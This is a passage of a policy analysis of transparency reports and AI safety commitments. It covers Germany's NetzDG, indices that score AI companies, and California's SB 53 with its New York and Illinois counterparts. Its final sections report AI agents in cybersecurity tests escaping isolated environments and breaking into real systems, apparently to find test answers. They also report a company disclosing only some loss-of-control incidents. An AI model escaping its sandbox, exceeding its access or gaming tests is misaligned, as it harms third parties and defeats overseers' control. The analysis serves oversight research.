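| Second, 2020 | 4,211 | 3,366 | 327 | 246,434 | 811,469 | 323,792 |

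Facebook's total fell by about a quarter over the three periods before the fine, then more than quadrupled in the next six months. Reddit, which also had a separate form but had not been fined, saw little change in its total during those six months. This suggests that the challenge had an effect that repeated reporting did not.

The comparison is far from conclusive. Users may have learned about the form from news of the fine, in which case complaints would have risen even if Facebook had changed nothing. TikTok's complaint total rose too, by a factor of 135 between the second half of 2019 and the first half of 2020, although the Office had fined only Facebook. TikTok may have gained users, changed its complaint form or learned from Facebook's case. Even after the rise, Facebook's total was only about 1% of YouTube's.

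A much larger change began in the second half of 2020, when Facebook started adding a link to the NetzDG form next to each post. By the first half of 2021, everyone in Germany had the link. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) gives 77,671 complaints for those six months, about 18 times as many as in the previous six. Illegal posts are very unlikely to have multiplied that quickly, so most of the increase probably came from the new link. This strongly supports the Office's view that many users had not been finding the form.

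Facebook did not fully adopt the Office's definition of a complaint. It still counted only complaints made through its NetzDG forms, and still did not check posts against German law when users reported them with the ordinary button. But users could now easily find a button that did lead to a legal check, which may have qualified Facebook for the Office's exception.

The 2021 report also covers the Office's second criticism in detail. It lists 129 people in three teams who could handle NetzDG complaints, names the outside companies that carried out the first review, and describes the staff's training.

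### Whether the fine caused the changes

Facebook began adding the new link at least a year after the fine, and by then it had other reasons to act. The government's September 2020 evaluation reported criticism of hidden forms, and a draft law would make clear that users must be able to complain directly from the content. In April 2021 the law was still a draft, but Facebook was already offering the link to everyone in Germany. Facebook may have been responding to the fine, preparing for the new law, or both.

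We therefore cannot tell how much the fine itself achieved. The evidence better supports the broader claim that outside pressure, and not the report alone, led to the new link. Facebook had filed reports with implausibly low totals without making the form much easier to find, and it added the link only after officials had objected to the design. The report was still useful, because the Office could compare the published total with Facebook's other figures.

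Some of Facebook's improvements came before the fine. When a complaint led to removal, Facebook acted within 24 hours in 68% of cases in the second half of 2018, 85% in the first half of 2019 and 87% after the fine. The first two percentages are based on only 159 and 239 complaints, and the Office may already have been asking questions. Reporting does not seem to have made networks faster in general, because over the same period YouTube's figure fell from 95% to 88% and Twitter's from 99% to 66%.

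In a legal review commissioned by the government, Martin Eifert found that several companies also gave more detail in successive reports. This suggests that repeated reporting can improve reports without a fine, although companies may have noticed what the Office was looking for. Eifert found that some companies said little beyond explaining why they wanted to prevent illegal content.

YouTube changed its moderation in a different way, by relying more on its own rules, which it checked before German law. In the first half of 2018, it removed 16,176 pieces of content only because they broke German law, about 28% of its removals after NetzDG complaints. By the second half of 2020, that number had fallen to 1,865, or 2.5%, although total removals had risen.

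Peukert thinks the NetzDG probably encouraged networks to tighten their rules. That would be a large effect, because networks remove posts worldwide if they break the networks' own rules, but block them only in Germany if they break just German law. But the companies also had commercial reasons to reduce abuse, and pressure from other countries could have led to the same changes. Even if the NetzDG was responsible, its removal deadlines and fines are a more likely cause than the reports.

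### Whether users were better off

The new link probably led Facebook to block more illegal posts, because more complaints through the form meant that more posts could get a legal check. In the second half of 2020, Facebook removed 1,276 of the 4,401 pieces of content that users reported through the form. It removed 1,122 under its own rules and blocked the other 154 only because they broke German law. Facebook would probably have left those 154 up if users had reported them through the ordinary button.

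These are Facebook's own decisions, however, and the reports do not show whether they were correct. Critics of the NetzDG feared overblocking, where networks remove legal posts to avoid fines. The government saw no sign of this because networks rejected most complaints, but that is weak evidence against overblocking. If a network receives 1,000 complaints, 100 of them about illegal posts, and removes 250 posts, it has rejected three quarters of the complaints but removed at least 150 legal posts.

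A 2021 study by Marc Liesching and colleagues found signs of overblocking. It also suggested that the law had no significant direct effect on the networks, because they removed so much under their own rules. The government disagrees, and says that complaint channels used to be hard to find and that networks responded slowly, if at all. Facebook's channel became much easier to find, which supports part of the government's case, but the change took three years and a fine.

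### What the regulator could check

The Office could question Facebook's total because it had other figures to compare it with. For some other statements, it could check only that the company had written something. The Office told the government that it could not verify what networks said about how they informed complainants and users of their decisions. It had faulted Facebook on this subject, among others, so a company could have corrected such a fault by adding a paragraph, whether or not it was true.

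Test complaints are a better check, because the tester knows what it reported and can see what the network does. From January 2019, the Office paid an outside company to examine the networks' complaint channels and send sample complaints through them. The company found that some channels were not user-friendly enough, which supported the Office's criticism of Facebook without relying on Facebook's figures. The Office did not renew the contract after 2020 and had not found a replacement by April 2021, so the tests had stopped by the time Facebook's complaints rose 18-fold.

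Challenging companies also took a lot of work. Parliament funded 32 NetzDG posts at the Office in 2018, and most were filled that year. The Office later said that each case took far more effort than expected and that it needed more senior lawyers and fewer clerks. By June 2020 it had opened 1,462 proceedings and issued only one fine, the one against Facebook.

Users' complaints about posts that networks had not removed led to 1,353 of the 1,462 proceedings, so one in 1,462 is not the share of reports that were wrong. The Office had closed about half of all cases without a penalty. It could fine a network over its removals only for a systematic failure, so a justified complaint about one post would not normally lead to a fine.

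We also can't tell from this case how often unchallenged reports were wrong. Instagram and Reddit also had separate forms and very low totals, so their reports may have left out complaints for the same reason as Facebook's. And if Facebook had received 400,000 complaints and reported 200,000, its total would have looked much like YouTube's and Twitter's, and the Office might have had no reason to investigate.

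## Scoring companies against voluntary commitments

Germany's Federal Office of Justice could fine Facebook because a law set out what its reports had to contain. No regulator enforces a purely voluntary commitment, so researchers and campaign groups have tried to hold companies to their promises by scoring them.

Most of these studies use a similar method. Researchers break a pledge into specific questions, called indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI models. They collect the company's published documents and decide whether these answer each question. Ideally, two people do this separately and then settle their disagreements. A company that meets 15 of 30 indicators scores 50%.

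The main limitation is that the score measures what a company discloses rather than what it does. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing gets no credit, while one that describes a careless test well may get full marks. A score can also rise because a company has disclosed something it was already doing.

### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Signatories chose which commitments to accept and reported on their own progress, and very large platforms did so every six months.

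In an assessment published in 2024, the researchers Mündges and Park concluded from the large platforms' first reports that the platforms had only partly complied. A later evaluation for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, covered the first half of 2024 and was also critical. Both relied heavily on the platforms' own reports, so a poor result could mean that a platform had done little or had described its work badly.

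Companies can also leave a voluntary scheme. Twitter left in May 2023, a few months after the Commission criticised its first report for lacking data. Such departures can raise the average score even if no remaining company improves, just as Hotstar's arrival lowered the average for subtitles on British streaming services.

In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from July that year. Signing is still voluntary, but the yearly DSA audits of very large platforms now cover the commitments they have signed. Several platforms dropped commitments before the change, and Google withdrew from those on fact-checking. Companies may therefore promise less when they expect to be audited, though this is a real loss only if they were keeping the commitments they dropped.

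### The White House commitments

In 2023 leading AI companies made their first major commitments to a government, in an agreement with the White House. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change.

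*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The average is 53.3% in the published results but 54% in the paper's abstract.

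The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Across three indicators, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies earned none. Those 11 may still have protected their models, because public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. But some disclosure is evidently possible, because Anthropic stated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they control access.

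### One indicator, step by step

Amazon's score for external red-teaming shows how the method works. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. The companies had promised to use "independent domain experts" for this, and Wang and colleagues made that promise one of their 30 indicators. They searched Amazon's public documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might qualify. Two researchers scored the evidence independently, and each had to give a source and a quotation. Amazon's final score was zero, with a note that the team had found no relevant evidence.

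Yet the same table records, under a different indicator, that Amazon reported using both internal and external red-teaming. Amazon did not get that point either, because it had not published the results. In January 2025, four weeks after the cut-off date, Schrantz (2025) replied on Amazon's behalf to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York policy institute. Schrantz wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

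Amazon's own statement is weak evidence, and developing methods with another company differs from letting independent experts test a model. But a score of zero does not establish that Amazon did no external testing. Changing this one answer would raise Amazon's total from 66.7% to 70%.

The two coders initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the coders were only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, enough to move a score by more than 20 percentage points.

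The whole team discussed each disagreement and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Disagreements over scoring are unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple. The order at the top is much less certain, and according to the text of another version of the paper, Anthropic and Microsoft tied with OpenAI.

### Points that do not reflect conduct

Some companies earned points for promises that did not apply to them. Amazon got the point for marking AI-generated audio because its Nova models do not produce audio. Such points help explain why the average for marking content was 92%, although the companies that do make images or audio also did well, averaging about 84%. By contrast, companies that largely do not develop models got no points for protecting model weights, even though Wang and colleagues accept that such protection makes little sense for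 them.

A yes-or-no indicator also gives strong and weak efforts the same credit. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but a year after the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues may have used a more lenient test, or OpenAI may have changed the programme before their cut-off date. Transformer also reported that programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

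Inside information can also change how a score should be read. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, but a whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or news reports, partly so that they could treat all companies alike. They scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, which for OpenAI may not have been GPT-4o. But if OpenAI also rushed its tests of the model they scored, its published documents might not have shown it.

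Companies could earn credit while acting against the purpose of a pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

The White House scores have no baseline, because nobody scored the same companies on the same indicators before July 2023. The researchers' automated search also covered all of 2023, including the months before the first companies signed, and their sources for Meta include posts from 2022. A company could therefore have scored well without doing anything new.

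The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the first group was already doing, which seems a more likely explanation than the two extra months they had. The first group also helped define the task, since the White House named several of those companies' models in the text.

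Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Membership could earn a company points for sharing information, but two such points are worth 6.7 percentage points and explain only a small part of the gap. Large companies with many safety staff may also have more to report and more people to write it up.

### Three rounds of a transparency index

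An index that scores companies repeatedly should be better at detecting change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third round. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

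| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Researchers' search | Companies' reports | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' search for six |

The 21-point rise in 2024 was, in one sense, a success for scoring. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and some companies created internal procedures for doing so. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the increase.

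However, the new information mostly described existing practices. Several companies stated for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, and several clarified that they did not pay people to create training data. A company that has never employed such workers can earn points by saying so, without improving anyone's pay or working conditions. Such disclosure may still be useful to researchers and customers, but it isn't evidence that the index changed how companies build or test their models.

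The drop in scores in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI, which scored 14. But the companies scored in both rounds all faced the same new test in 2025, and their losses varied widely. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. We would expect more even losses if a harder test alone were responsible. Differences in how the researchers got their information do not fully explain the pattern either, since they had to gather Anthropic's information themselves but not Meta's, yet Meta lost far more points.

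Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Even so, its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

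Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low place but gain little from a high one. If so, companies feel only a weak form of the pressure from readers that supporters of disclosure hope for. It might get a company to publish a missing document, but would give it little reason to disclose more than its competitors.

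### Four rounds of safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety itself in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It gathers evidence on 37 indicators and sends it to seven outside experts, who grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute then averages the results. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how a grade was reached, as they can with a White House score.

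The index has come out four times since November 2024. Grades for the first edition come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The table leaves out the July 2025 edition.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
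| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No grade | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No grade | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No grade | No grade | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in score can change a grade. In July 2026, OpenAI scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. In that edition, the institute also added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and one new expert joined the panel, so OpenAI's lower grade might reflect these small changes to the assessment.

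xAI's fall is larger, but part of it may come from disclosing less. It did not return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Other indicators record whether a company has signed the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice for AI, or has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. A company can earn credit for these by signing something.

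The three highest-ranked companies all got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. We would expect this pattern if publishing documents is easier than working out how to control such AI. The low grades do not show that these companies neglect the problem, since there may be no known solution yet.

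Part of the index measures something closer to conduct. Outside researchers run standard tests on the companies' models, for example to see if the models refuse harmful requests, and a company cannot improve these results by rewriting a report. For most other indicators, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Meta has improved the most steadily. The institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Paying for such reports is a modest change in conduct. But Meta's score on a separate transparency index halved between 2024 and 2025, so whether it appears to be improving depends on the index. Meta may also have made the safety changes because of new laws or competition, and there is no similar group of unscored companies to compare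 it with.

### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, is easy to check. Seven of the 16 signatories are in the AI Safety Index. Five of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks by June 2026. Z.ai had not, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, had no framework either.

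Companies that signed were therefore more likely to have published a framework, but the comparison includes only two non-signatories, both Chinese. Some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had frameworks before Seoul. The institute also notes that companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

The companies' promises in these documents became weaker in one important respect. In Seoul they had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches such a limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts on the panel complained of a "moving goalpost". A scoring system that rewarded longer and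 more detailed frameworks could have recorded this period as progress.

In defence of the change, the companies can argue that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of a joint slowdown or pause, provided that rivals stop too and everyone can verify it. A company that withdraws a promise it would not have kept is also more honest than one that leaves it in place. But a pledge that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection, and the companies made these revisions as the models were becoming much more capable.

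The G7's Hiroshima framework is harder to score because companies did not sign its code of conduct as they signed the White House pledges, so a developer that sends no report has not clearly broken a promise. The AI Safety Index tracks whether companies have submitted a report, which does not measure whether they follow the code. The OECD published a comparison of the first reports in September 2025, but based it on the companies' own answers.

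These schemes also overlap, so companies can count the same work several times. Testing for dangerous abilities, for instance, counts towards the White House, Seoul and G7 commitments. When the Brennan Center asked Google how it had kept its White House promise to share information about risks, Google's reply, in the same collection of emails as Schrantz's, listed its signing of the later Seoul commitments as evidence.

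Anthropic more usefully publishes a page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, although they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic has met every commitment. They also disagree with some companies' accounts of what they have done. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

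### The rise and decline of voluntary platform reports

Internet companies already had a longer history of voluntary reporting. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 2010, when Google published figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information. Google had received more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon published their own reports.

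Six companies produced such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015. Much of the growth followed Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Companies had a strong reason to publish then, because the reports mainly described government demands and helped to reassure customers. Reports on how companies enforced their own rules came later, beginning with the online marketplace Etsy in 2015.

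Scoring contributed to this growth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ranked companies on how well they protected users from government demands, and high scorers such as Apple and WordPress publicised their results. Twitter also revised its reports to follow a guide from two research organisations. As with the AI indices, the clearest effects were on the reports.

By 2021, 88 technology companies had published at least one report. That total is cumulative, so it would not fall if companies stopped reporting. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major platforms since then, and by early 2024 X was no longer updating its transparency pages. Voluntary reporting had lasted more than a decade, but it depended on companies continuing to see a benefit.

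Like the early DSA reports, these voluntary reports were hard to compare or check. Some critics saw them as marketing. Others worried that the cost of producing them took money away from more substantive work on reducing harm.

### Whether voluntary commitments led to laws

Supporters of voluntary commitments say low scores don't reflect part of the commitments' purpose, which was to set expectations for companies until laws could follow. The White House pledges were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, said the pledges had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments around the world. Several people told Transformer that pledges were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible rules.

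A good deal of evidence supports this view. The DSA made reports on content moderation compulsory after platforms had published them voluntarily for years, and the disinformation code became part of the same system. American states have since required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which the companies had first developed voluntarily. The indices may have had some influence too. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Foundation Model Transparency Index contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

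A voluntary scheme can therefore affect conduct indirectly even if its signatories change very little. This benefit would not appear in any company's score. It is hard to measure because lawmakers might have passed similar laws anyway, perhaps sooner if the pledges had not reassured them.

Edelman's work on employment law suggests that companies that write the first version of a norm can also influence how demanding the eventual law is. A developer that sees its pledges as a step towards regulation should have little reason to lobby against laws with similar contents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements about safety that did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

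Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the latest index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Two years earlier, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

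## The first year of reporting laws for frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027. No study has yet measured whether any of these laws makes AI less dangerous. The evidence from California's first year consists of the documents that developers published, accusations that OpenAI broke the law, and several incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests.

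### What California requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. According to the text in AGORA, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

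When large developers publish a report with a new model, they must also state in it how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so, unless it committed to involving them in its framework. Developers can include the information in an ordinary system card, so those that already published detailed cards may have had little to add.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count as critical:

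- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception do not count)

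The first three kinds become reportable only after the harm has happened. A near miss counts only if it involves deception.

The law requires periodic summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send. Its framework must still explain how it assesses this risk.

Incident reports and whistleblower reports, like these summaries, are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has reported a particular incident. The documents that companies publish will be easier for investigators to check later. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed,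 as far as it safely can, and keep the removed information for five years.

### A company's own rules become binding

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that violates its own framework also breaks the law. For example, a company might promise in its framework that an outside laboratory will check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it then releases a model without that check, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, even though SB 53 itself does not require such checks. A competitor that wrote only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate" could skip the check without breaking the law.

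This makes a framework much stronger than a voluntary commitment, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company also seems free to relax a rule just before a release and publish the change up to 30 days later, though it would have to explain why. Companies did not have to give a reason when they weakened their voluntary pledges.

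While amending SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on whistleblowers, outside readers and the Attorney General's staff. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

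### New York, Illinois and the EU

The three state laws resemble one another, but the EU's system differs in who receives the reports and how large the fines can be.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main intervals | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Internal-use summaries every three months | Yearly audit from 2028 | Report on each new model |
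| Recipient | Public; state agency in confidence | Public; state agency in confidence | Public; state agency in confidence | EU's AI Office; the public sees summaries at most |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Independent auditor | Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

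New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. But like California's law, it largely defines incidents by death, injury or catastrophe, so the shorter deadline applies to much the same rare events. The reports are also exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In November 2026 a new state office opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

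Each state collects its own confidential reports, so perhaps no regulator sees everything a developer has disclosed. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators could then check whether a developer had told two states different things. Similar comparisons exposed the gaps in Facebook's German report and X's moderation records.

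Illinois relies more on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill, which passed the legislature with broad support, requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices (Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The Gujarat experiment suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors and on whether anyone rechecks their work.

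The EU can impose much larger fines than New York. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million under the AI Act, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. But pressure from readers is likely to matter less in Europe than in California, where the release report is public.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance".

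In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier had its own safeguards. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

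OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results. These included a "critical" rating, the highest on the scale, for Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI did disclose that the model was dangerous. The company says the older framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer one explains how this work fits particular legal requirements. However, the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control. If so, those results cannot replace the missing tier.

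Outsiders cannot tell why the tiers are missing. If OpenAI never assigned them, it may have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but broken SB 53's separate requirement to summarise the results in its release reports. Investigators could settle this by asking for the internal assessments. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

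The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI's promise was so specific. A promise to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to break. If OpenAI faces consequences for the missing tiers, other developers may respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones. Fines for three violations would total at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a much smaller share for OpenAI, so bad publicity may matter more than the fines.

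The case also gives an early view of how legally required frameworks differ from voluntary ones. OpenAI wrote a new document for regulators but kept relying on its older one for its most serious safety decisions, much as the theory of symbolic compliance predicts. But the new document covers loss of control, which the older one reportedly did not. If OpenAI starts publishing its assessments of loss of control, SB 53 will have produced information that the company did not previously provide.

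### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to their test.

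California's government said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although the law is meant to give officials early warning about dangerous AI and the attack was one of the clearest warnings of the year. There were no reports of death or injury, or of damage near the $1 billion that would make the incident catastrophic. The closest match in the law's definition is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got around controls, but breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception.

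OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, on 21 July, and published a fuller report on 26 August. Keeping it secret would have been difficult, because Hugging Face knew someone had broken in. OpenAI also said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. These are changes in conduct by the company's own account, but the attack is a more likely cause than any reporting duty.

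In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

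According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, roughly a third. OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving out the rest, such as considering them trivial, and no court has yet tested the figures. But the gap is similar to the one between self-audits and inspections in Norway.

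The lawsuit is the main enforcement case of SB 53's first year, but it is about conduct that SB 53 did not clearly cover. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, which could affect the company's conduct far more than the penalties.

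### How long incidents took to surface

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic revealed that its own Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company found the incidents only after OpenAI's news prompted it to look for them. In each case, Anthropic had believed that the test environment was cut off from the internet.

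The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had been online. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the break-in on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

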